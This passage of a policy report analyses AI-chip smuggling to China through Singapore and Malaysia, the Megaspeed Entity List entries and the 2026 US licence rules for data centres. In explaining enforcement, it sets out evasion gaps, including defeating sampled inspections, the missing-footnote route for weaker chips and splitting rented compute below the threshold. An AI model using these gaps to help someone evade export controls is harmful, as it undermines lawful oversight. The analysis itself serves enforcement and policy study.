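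The main charge in the Aperia case is fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendants dishonestly told a supplier that Aperia would use the servers. They do not have to show that the servers reached China or that anyone needed an American licence. Singapore can also act on false customs declarations. When Shanmugam announced the case, he suspected that companies had misstated the servers' final destination in documents for government agencies.

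The charges against Shi go further and work rather like GP10. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the 917 servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Singapore's law on the benefits of crime can therefore apply to a server's next owner, as GP10 can, if that owner knew enough about its origin. Singapore's police can arrest the owner and seize property, whereas BIS would need another government's help.

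A truthful buyer is harder to stop. If Aperia had told Dell that it was a reseller with a customer in Malaysia and put Malaysia on the customs forms, it would have made no false statement in Singapore, even if the Malaysian customer later sent the servers to China. Dell might still have refused the order or asked who the customer was.

Customs officers also see only goods that pass through their ports. Singapore's trade ministry said in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Nvidia billed businesses in Singapore for far more, but most of those products went straight to other countries. So Nvidia's sales to Singapore customers are a poor guide to how many chips pass through Singapore.

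Singapore has also had trouble getting evidence from abroad. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police investigating Megaspeed and other companies asked Supermicro for information and got only limited cooperation. They raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, with little result. As of 8 April 2026, the United States had not approached Singapore about the involvement of Singaporean companies or people in the March indictment.

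The law may explain some of this, since American prosecutors cannot freely share grand jury evidence. It is still strange, given that Washington complains about diversion through Singapore. The two governments are now working on a mechanism to help enforce the American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

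Malaysia began from a weaker position because its trade ministry first had to work out whether anyone had broken a Malaysian law. The ministry opened an inquiry into the Singapore servers in March 2025 (The Star, *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore*, 2025). On 14 July 2025 it announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. Companies also had to give at least 30 days' notice if they knew or reasonably suspected that an unlisted item would be misused.

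The permit gives Malaysian customs officers their own grounds to stop a crate of Nvidia servers at Port Klang, without having to decide whether an American licence was necessary. The requirement came too late for the sales in the Aperia charges, which ended in February 2025, and for the $510 million worth of servers that left for China that spring. It also depends on somebody applying for the permit or an officer opening the crate, and a smuggler who describes AI servers as ordinary computer parts will not apply. The permit does not restrict a Malaysian data centre that keeps the chips and rents their computing power to a customer in China.

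Taiwan, where Supermicro's servers stopped on their way to Southeast Asia, has also brought charges under its own criminal law. In August 2026, its prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal server exports to China. The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

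These prosecutions are useful to the United States, but they depend on each government's priorities. Singapore wants to protect its reputation as an honest place to do business, which false statements to suppliers damage. It has much less interest in deciding which Chinese companies may buy American chips, particularly because China is one of its largest trading partners.

### What an inspection can establish

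An end-use check is a visit to find out whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and whether the declared user is using them. BIS may conduct one before approving a sale or after delivery. In a foreign country, it normally needs the cooperation of the host government and the company. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore officials in June 2025 for a voluntary check, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check* (2026).

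Counting boxes doesn't show an inspector what is in them. Reading the serial numbers on the outside is slightly better, but the labels can be removed with a hair dryer, as happened in the Supermicro case. To confirm which chips are inside, the inspector has to open some servers, switch them on and read the identity of the chips electronically.

An inspector can test a random sample instead of every machine. Suppose a buyer should have 1,000 servers but has sent 300 to China and replaced them with replicas. If the inspector picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are real is about 0.7 to the tenth power, or 3 percent. If only 20 are replicas, the chance rises to about 82 percent. A sample of ten is therefore likely to reveal a large diversion, like the one alleged in New York, but would probably miss a small one. The test works only if the inspector chooses the machines and the owner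 cannot bring in real servers from elsewhere for the day.

The date of the visit is a bigger limitation. Most of the real servers that prosecutors can trace to China had left by mid-May 2025, seven months before the Commerce Department's inspection in December. A perfect inspection then would have uncovered the scheme without bringing any of them back. Even if inspectors had come in April, they might have found every server in place, a few days before lorries came to collect them.

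Inspectors can learn more from evidence that is hard to move or fake at short notice. AI servers in use need a lot of electricity and cooling, and they generate months of power bills and network traffic. A buyer with $2.5 billion worth of servers should have large data centres to house them. If many are still boxed in a rented warehouse long after delivery, the inspector should ask why, even if every box contains a real server. Chips lose value quickly as new models come out, so an honest owner has a strong reason to start using them soon.

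### BIS's officers and budget

BIS has few people to make these visits. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. One of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia, according to Grunewald and Fist's June 2025 report on smuggling. That officer was responsible for every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Agents visiting from the United States and commercial staff at embassies also carry out checks. BIS made about 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023.

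Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, an increase of 23 percent. The money pays for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice the 2026 budget.

More officers would help, although it takes time to train them and agree postings with host governments. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could visit a new data centre several times in its first year, build contacts with Malaysian customs and arrive at short notice. Even ten such officers could not watch every server between visits. Supermicro had its own auditors and much better access to its customer than BIS did, and the alleged scheme still lasted about two years.

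### Checking location remotely

Proposals for location verification would have the chip itself provide evidence of where it is. The simplest method uses the speed of light. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

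No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor that replies to a landmark server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds must be within 450 kilometres of it. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

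The owner can delay a chip's reply to a landmark but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is weak evidence of location, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer might be in China or might be in Johor with a bad connection. Forwarding the landmark's message to China would not help a smuggler, because the detour adds time. Extracting the chip's secret key would help, because another computer in Johor could then answer in the chip's place. The method also requires the chip to be switched on and connected, with enough landmarks nearby.

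In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was not where it should be. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025.

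Nvidia has opposed building tracking or shutdown features into its hardware, arguing that they would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. In December 2025, however, it announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. An honest data centre might welcome the software, but a buyer like Company-1 would not install it, so it helps mainly if sellers or BIS make it a condition of the sale.

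The political objection is that foreign customers may not want American hardware that reports its location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf could have similar worries and consider Huawei chips instead. A design that measures only a chip's reply time would reduce this problem, because it reveals roughly how far away the chip is but not what work it is doing.

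Location verification would make diversion quicker to detect, though it would not prevent it. If Company-1's servers had been required to respond to a weekly check, thousands would have stopped responding in May 2025, and Supermicro would have had little excuse for waiting until August to ask why. One missed response proves little, since a power cut or a broken network card could cause it. But a manufacturer that saw a whole shipment stop responding and kept selling to the same customer would have difficulty persuading BIS that it knew nothing.

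## The listing of Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed International, a Singapore data centre company, and six other firms to the Entity List. Bloomberg had called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and American investigators had been looking into it since 2024. Within hours Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that BIS had left out the provision that would have covered Nvidia's chips. He is right about weaker chips made outside the United States, but not about the advanced chips that made Megaspeed a concern.

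### From a games business to $4.6 billion of hardware

Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, traces the company to 7Road International, registered in Singapore in September 2015. Bloomberg described 7Road International as a spin-off of a Chinese gaming enterprise. In March 2023 it took the name Megaspeed and passed to Huang Le Limited. That November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner.

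Huang Le is also the name of an executive known in English as Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. American officials say she was its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August, but has not explained what she did there between November 2023 and her departure. A supplier that checked only the current directors might therefore not have learned who ran the company. Company records now list Tan Yong Pong as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

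Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That is almost twice what Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro indictment, ordered. A company in Singapore or Malaysia without a Chinese parent could then usually import advanced chips without an American licence, so the size of the purchases does not show that any were unlawful.

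*The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

Whether anyone broke the law could depend on who really bought the servers under that arrangement. If Speedmatrix bought them for itself and rented their computing power to Alibaba, the sale was probably lawful at the time. If Apex was the real purchaser, the sale needed a licence because Apex's parent is in China. Lending Speedmatrix the money would not by itself have made Apex the purchaser, but an investigator would want to know who chose the equipment and who could sell it.

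### The investigations and the replies

The Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) described the US investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited Megaspeed that month with Singapore officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

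Nvidia said publicly in October 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that any products had been diverted. This is compatible with its decision in June to stop selling to Megaspeed, because a supplier may drop a customer under investigation without concluding that the customer is guilty. But Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding no diversion, and a visit shows only what was on site that day. The "no sell" list also would not necessarily have stopped deliveries, since Megaspeed could obtain Nvidia hardware from server makers such as Aivres.

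Singapore's investigation continues too. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American export controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

Megaspeed has disputed the press reports, saying that verifiable evidence does not support them. On 12 November it announced that an American law firm would count all of Megaspeed's graphics processors and review its compliance with export controls. A count could be useful if the firm opened the machines and published the results, but Megaspeed had chosen the firm and was paying it. Megaspeed did not respond to *The Straits Times* about the listing. Alibaba publicly denied that Apex had ever diverted advanced chips subject to American restrictions, and said it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

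When BIS listed Megaspeed, there were no publicly reported criminal charges against the company. The 8 December charges in the Supermicro case are against an executive who allegedly worked on Megaspeed's behalf, and they have not yet been tested in court.

### Why BIS acted in November

BIS needed only reasonable cause to list the company. It may well have had that by June 2025, yet it waited another 17 months.

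The criminal investigation is one possible reason. The Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Prosecutors sometimes prefer that a suspect not change its behaviour while they collect evidence. But Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the BIS visit, which reduced the advantage of keeping quiet.

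CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) reviewed the titles of the 14 rules BIS had published earlier in 2026. Only two concerned the Entity List: one removed a Turkish company and the other removed two addresses of a Hong Kong company. The pause in additions makes it more likely that the trade truce with China slowed ordinary listings, but it doesn't show that the truce delayed Megaspeed's.

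Publicity probably influenced when BIS listed Megaspeed. By mid-November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left his post amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. Bot Mutiny cites a CNBC report that he was returning to lead the company when BIS announced the listing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new licence rules of 16 November the first policy response to the scandal. In those rules, BIS warned that it might add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. The rules took effect on 19 November, and BIS listed Megaspeed four days later.

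House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Those records might show whether anyone at BIS had proposed a listing earlier.

### Seven names

The new entries took effect when BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 23 November, two days before the Federal Register published it. All of the other six companies except Apex belong to Megaspeed's group.

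| Listed company | Country under which BIS listed it | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company, formerly 7Road International |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | An Alibaba company |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary |
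| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

BIS said it listed all seven because of a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. It did not describe a particular diversion, name a recipient or say who owned whom. The addresses suggest a connection between some of the companies. Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International share three addresses. One of these, unit B0342 in a Johor commercial complex, is next to a unit that BIS listed for MSFusion.

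Every entry imposes a licence requirement for "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial. Goods already aboard a carrier on 23 November could proceed under the previous rules if they arrived by 23 December.

BIS may have listed PT Megaspeed International under the wrong country. It is listed under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry says the company is neither a Malaysian entity nor a data centre tenant there, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listing normally covers a company's addresses only in the country under which BIS lists it, as Cleary Gottlieb's *US significantly expands export control restricted party lists to reach affiliates* explains. A supplier could therefore argue that it may send ordinary servers to the company's Jakarta office without a licence. The argument would fail if the supplier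 knew that the servers were for Megaspeed in Singapore. It would also fail for advanced chips, which now need a licence for Indonesia unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

### McGuire's objection

Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports McGuire's argument that the listing did not ban shipments of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed and had "ZERO effect!" Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so American rules cover them only through a foreign direct product rule, and BIS gave Megaspeed's entry no footnote that would apply such a rule.

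He suggested that either Commerce had made a drafting error or somebody had weakened the listing on purpose. He added that BIS had applied a foreign direct product rule to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. BIS did give Inspur's subsidiaries a footnote 4 designation in 2025, so its absence from Megaspeed's listing is at least surprising.

But a Taiwanese chip can become subject to the EAR even without a footnote, through the advanced computing rule in section 734.9(h). Nvidia's advanced chips meet that rule's product test. Once such a chip is subject to the EAR, the plain words of Megaspeed's entry apply to it.

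The argument therefore depends on which destinations section 734.9(h) covers. The section has applied worldwide only since the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Before that, it would generally not have covered a Taiwanese-made chip bound for a Singapore company without a Chinese parent, and McGuire's criticism would have been largely correct. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left doubt about how much of it still applied. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h). That removed the strongest support for McGuire's position four days before BIS listed Megaspeed.

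McGuire also conceded that the new country-wide controls "do already impose a license requirement" on chips going to Malaysia. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because BIS can require a licence for a Taiwanese-made chip going to Malaysia only if the chip is subject to the EAR, and if it is, the Entity List entry covers it too.

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan sells Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips to Speedmatrix in Johor. The chips contain little controlled American content and have never been in the United States.

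| | Entry as published | The same entry with footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip under 3A090 | Subject to the EAR under section 734.9(h). Licence required, denial presumed | Same result |
| Weaker chip outside 3A090 | Normally not subject to the EAR. No licence | Subject to the EAR through the footnote. Licence required, denial presumed |
| Weaker chip in a server shipped from the United States | Subject to the EAR. Licence required, denial presumed | Same result |

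The third case matters because many servers ship from American factories, as Supermicro's did. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including a foreign chip fitted into a server. To take advantage of the missing footnote, a supplier would have to keep both the chips and the assembly outside the country.

Press accounts disagreed about the scope of the listing. Bonifacic (2026), in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, wrote that no American company, including Nvidia, could sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence. That is too broad, because an American company could arrange the sale in the second row of the table without one. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, identified a gap for less powerful chips, and that reading fits the regulations best.

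The better reading is that footnotes bring *additional* goods under the EAR, while the entry itself covers "all items" already subject to the EAR and makes no exception for those that are subject to it because of section 734.9(h). A supplier's lawyer could still argue that BIS created the footnotes because ordinary entries do not cover foreign-made goods, so an entry without a footnote should cover only American goods.

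The case is harder if the distributor sells the chips to a Taiwanese assembler, which will build them into servers that Speedmatrix has ordered. If Speedmatrix is not a party to that sale, the plain entry may not require a licence for it, even if the chips are advanced. Footnote 4 would require one if the distributor knew about the order. The footnote matters little for advanced chips, because the assembler would need a licence to deliver the finished servers anyway. If the chips are weaker, neither sale would need a licence without the footnote.

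### What the listing adds

McGuire was closer to the truth in asking what the listing accomplished. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, the four countries where Megaspeed's companies are based. The listing did not create that requirement, but it replaced the case-by-case review under the country-wide rule with a presumption of denial. The entry would also remain if BIS later removed one of those countries from the rule.

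The listing made a greater difference for most other American goods. Before it, Speedmatrix could usually buy ordinary American processors and network equipment without a licence, and now it needs one. That could seriously inconvenience a company trying to expand a data centre, because a server full of advanced chips is of little use without the equipment that connects it to other servers.

Without the footnote, Megaspeed can still legally buy weaker foreign-made chips. These could run smaller AI models or handle the ordinary computing a data centre needs alongside its AI work. But they are a poor replacement for the chips in which Megaspeed invested billions, and most advanced AI training would be slower and more expensive on them. The gap in the listing is therefore much narrower than "zero effect" suggests.

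BIS could close the gap by adding footnote 4 to the entries. That might be harder now than it would have been in November, because modifying an existing entry takes a unanimous committee vote. If the omission was a typing error, BIS could try to publish a correction instead. As of early December 2026, Commerce had not publicly answered McGuire or published a correction to the seven entries.

### The machines already installed

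A listing applies to new exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so it does not require Megaspeed to switch off servers it already has or return them to their supplier. If Speedmatrix had 500 lawfully bought servers in Johor on 22 November, it could still run all of them on 24 November.

Keeping them running is another matter, and the answer depends on what somebody supplies:

| Planned dealing | Does the Entity List require a licence? |
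|---|---|
| Speedmatrix goes on using its servers | No |
| A Malaysian technician repairs a board without replacing anything | No |
| An American company sends a replacement power supply | Yes |
| A Taiwanese company sends an ordinary memory module with little US content | Normally no, but footnote 4 would usually require one |
| A workshop in Singapore repairs an advanced server and sends it back | Yes, because returning it is a re-export to a listed company |
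| Nvidia issues a new software key for the hardware | Yes, if the key is subject to the EAR |

Software that anyone can download from Nvidia without restriction is generally outside the EAR, so Speedmatrix would not necessarily lose every update. The listing is more likely to affect support that Nvidia provides only to individual customers. Even without that support, a large operator could keep most of its computing power for a long time, because equipment fails gradually and the operator could repair some machines with working parts from others.

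GP10 could change several of those answers. If somebody supplied the servers without a required licence, GP10 bars anyone who knows this from using or repairing them, even if the repair needs no new parts. The listing does not establish such a violation. In it, BIS described a risk that the companies would divert chips, whereas in its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS said a past violation was highly probable for a whole class of product. A repairer who had read only the Megaspeed notice would have good reason to ask for purchase records, but BIS would need more evidence to show that the repairer knew of a violation.

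The December charges make that question more urgent. They may identify particular servers, but an allegation about one shipment is not evidence that all $4.6 billion of hardware is involved in a violation. A technician working on a server whose serial number appears in the indictment would be in a very different position from one working on an unrelated machine in Johor.

### Hosts, suppliers and customers

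The Entity List does not normally stop a Malaysian company from renting space and electricity to Speedmatrix, because neither involves exporting goods, software or technology subject to the EAR. It also lets a customer rent Speedmatrix's computing power, although the customer might need a licence to send Speedmatrix controlled software. The separate rules on remote access now limit large-scale service for Chinese companies.

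Malaysia went further. Tan reports that its investment authority said it would tell every data centre operator in the country about the seven companies and advise against hosting them, leasing them space or providing them with services. The advice is not a ban, but an operator that depends on American chips has a strong reason to follow it. If the Johor data centre ended its contract, Speedmatrix's servers would stop running, which BIS could not have achieved through the entry alone.

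BIS relies on companies' caution in much the same way. It says that dealings "of any nature" with listed companies raise a red flag, and Liang quotes its advice to American companies to proceed carefully. Banks, insurers and repair firms may therefore avoid Megaspeed even where no licence requirement applies. This makes the listing more effective but can also deprive a company of lawful services before anyone has proved a case against it.

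### A new company at the same address

Megaspeed could not escape the entry by changing its name again, because a renamed company is still the same legal person. BIS listed 7Road International as an alias partly to help suppliers recognise the company. Name-screening software might miss a newer name, and the supplier would then be liable for the unlicensed sale even if it had made an honest mistake.

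A newly registered company would be a different legal person, so even if Swiftdata owned it, the listing would not cover it until BIS named it or the Affiliates Rule returned. Even if the rule returned, it might not apply to a company whose shares were all owned by a private individual. Using a listed address would not bring the new company under the listing either, because BIS attached the addresses to named companies and did not list them as address-only entries. A supplier should still treat a matching address as a red flag.

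Moving the Johor servers to the new company would be harder than registering it. The listing would not by itself require a licence for Speedmatrix to sell them to an unlisted buyer, because the seller is not one of the four parties whose presence on the Entity List triggers a licence requirement. But the sale would be an in-country transfer, because the buyer would become the new end user. Since 19 November, such transfers of advanced chips in Malaysia have required a licence unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

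If Speedmatrix transferred the servers without the licence, GP10 would apply to them from then on. Even if the new company passed every check against the Entity List, a repairer who knew how it had acquired the servers could not lawfully service them. If the weaker foreign-made servers were outside the EAR to begin with, transferring them would need no American licence, and neither the Entity List nor GP10 would restrict them after the transfer.

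## The 2026 licence rules for Chinese-owned buyers, transit countries and data centres

The rules that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 require a licence if the chips are going to certain countries, or if the company using their computing power has its headquarters in China. BIS doesn't have to name individual companies under these rules, as it had to do four days later, when it named seven to restrict Megaspeed's group. It had applied a similar headquarters test to buyers since 2023. For about a year, however, exporters could dispute whether that test still applied, because of a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

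### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January 2025 and extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide. Buyers in 18 allied countries could still get chips fairly freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained cut off. Most other countries could receive limited quantities.

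BIS set those limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and data centre companies vetted by BIS could import more. A licence exception allowed small buyers to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year each, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

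Chip companies and allied governments protested against the AI diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with its licence requirements. BIS promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

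The formal rescission took another 18 months. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce. Read literally, they made an unlicensed shipment of H100s to a Malaysian company a violation, and GP10 would then have applied to the chips. Exporters treated such sales as lawful because of BIS's statement, and any later penalty would have been very hard to defend in court.

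### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

Buyers with Chinese parent companies faced more uncertainty. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had introduced the headquarters test, which covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 rules as an effort to close loopholes.

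The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. When BIS stopped enforcing it, critics claimed that no enforceable rule prevented those subsidiaries from buying advanced chips without a licence. American officials denied this, saying that BIS had given up only what the Diffusion Rule added and that the older requirement, based on where a buyer is headquartered, still applied.

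The critics had a reasonable argument about the text. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule "restores" earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, which BIS would not have needed to do if those requirements were still fully in place. The officials had the better argument about purpose, because nobody at BIS had announced that Chinese subsidiaries could buy freely. A subsidiary that bought anyway took a risk, but prosecutors would have had trouble proving that it wilfully broke a rule whose status lawyers disputed.

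BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it receives them. BIS also chose not to require operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips they had already installed.

GP10 lists all three of those acts. If the licence requirement had never lapsed, as officials maintained, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand that bought 400 servers without a licence in January 2026 received them unlawfully. Once the subsidiary read the guidance, it would have known this, and GP10 would have required it to switch the servers off and the technicians who maintained them to stop work unless BIS gave permission. BIS spared them this by declining to enforce the rule, which it left unchanged. The subsidiary would still need a licence for a replacement chip, and it could not safely sell the servers, because selling is a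 separate act under GP10.

BIS may have believed that the law was clear but been lenient because it accepted that its own announcement had confused people. Shutting down the machines would also have hurt the data centres' other customers. Critics could still take the leniency as an admission that the gap was real.

### Renting computing power

A Chinese company can use chips without buying them. It can open an account with a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, upload a program and training data, and download the finished AI model a few weeks later, all without the chips leaving Malaysia.

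In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014 and took a similar view of software that runs on an American server. A foreign customer could use the software remotely without anybody exporting it, provided that the customer could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

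Under those opinions, neither the Entity List nor GP10 covers most rented computing. An Entity List entry requires a licence to supply goods, software or technology, but computing time is a service. GP10's ban on "use" arguably covers a remote customer, but it applies only after a violation connected with the item, and a Malaysian-owned data centre could usually buy its chips lawfully.

BIS narrowed this freedom slightly on 13 May 2025 in a policy statement on cloud providers. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knew that the data centre would use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre that already had the chips might need a licence to start using them this way. BIS regulated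 the chips' end use instead of the rental, which left the 2009 opinion in place.

The warning had little effect on ordinary commercial rentals. A chip distributor in Taiwan rarely knows who a data centre's customers are, and is even less likely to know what they will do with their models. A Chinese company training a chatbot would not have met the military condition anyway.

### Section 744.24

The November 2026 rule uses the same legal method but drops the military condition. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR. This section requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if a person has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries, as well as their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

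The rental itself is still not an export, but BIS requires a licence for the chips that make it possible. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule materially narrows the agency's old position without entirely reversing it. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country and depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway is therefore covered if its customer is a large Chinese AI company. The control does not extend to a data centre in Virginia, because an American operator that installs chips there is not exporting, re-exporting or transferring them within a foreign country.

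Computing power is significant when its total exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's published specifications can be used to convert this threshold into a number of chips. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, a shortcut that the controls do not count. A GB200 module has two Blackwell processors, each performing about 5,000 trillion such operations per second.

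| | H100 | GB200 module |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 2 × 5,000 × 8 = 80,000 |
| 12,000,000 divided by the TPP | 757.96 | 150 |
| Smallest number above the threshold | 758 | 151 |
| In standard equipment | 95 servers of eight chips | Five racks of 36 modules |

Four full GB200 racks total 11.52 million TPP, just under the threshold. If the 32 racks that Aivres supplied to the Indonesian company held GB200s, they totalled about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. In that case, supplying them for INF Tech's use today would need a licence under section 744.24 as well as the separate licence for Indonesia.

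The threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI developers, and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer import in a year. But it limits the speed of computing and not the total amount, so it slows the training of a model like DeepSeek's V3 without preventing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. It used 2,048 of them, well above the new threshold. A customer with 757 chips, just below the threshold, could in principle do the same work in about five months.

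BIS adds together the computing power a customer rents across an operator's "linked data centers", so the operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the customer's work among them. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Bangkok, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, and BIS counts the total of about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

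The customer can divide its business more easily. It might rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies whose data centres are not connected. Training one model across both would be slow, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for the public is much easier to split up, since different sites can answer different users. The linked-site rule is therefore better suited to training models than to running them, which can need just as many chips.

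The rules also cover indirect service. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H100s in Johor and passes all the capacity on to a company in Shanghai, the data centre is supplying the Shanghai company. BIS expects exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership thoroughly. But the licence requirement still depends on knowledge, and a reseller can lie about its customer.

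Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, are exempt because BIS considers them less dangerous. Alibaba could therefore rent thousands of chips to recommend goods to shoppers without triggering the requirement. The exemption will be difficult to check, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. An operator would have to look at what its customer is running, which many customers would not allow, or rely on the customer's word.

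BIS also limited use of the de minimis rule, which exempts foreign-made goods that contain little enough American content. Under section 744.24, a re-exporter that knows of the prohibited use may not rely on that rule for a US-origin chip inside a foreign-made server.

### Changes of use and services already running

A data centre may buy chips to serve permitted customers and later take on a Chinese customer. BIS treats that change as an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original purchase and the chips do not move.

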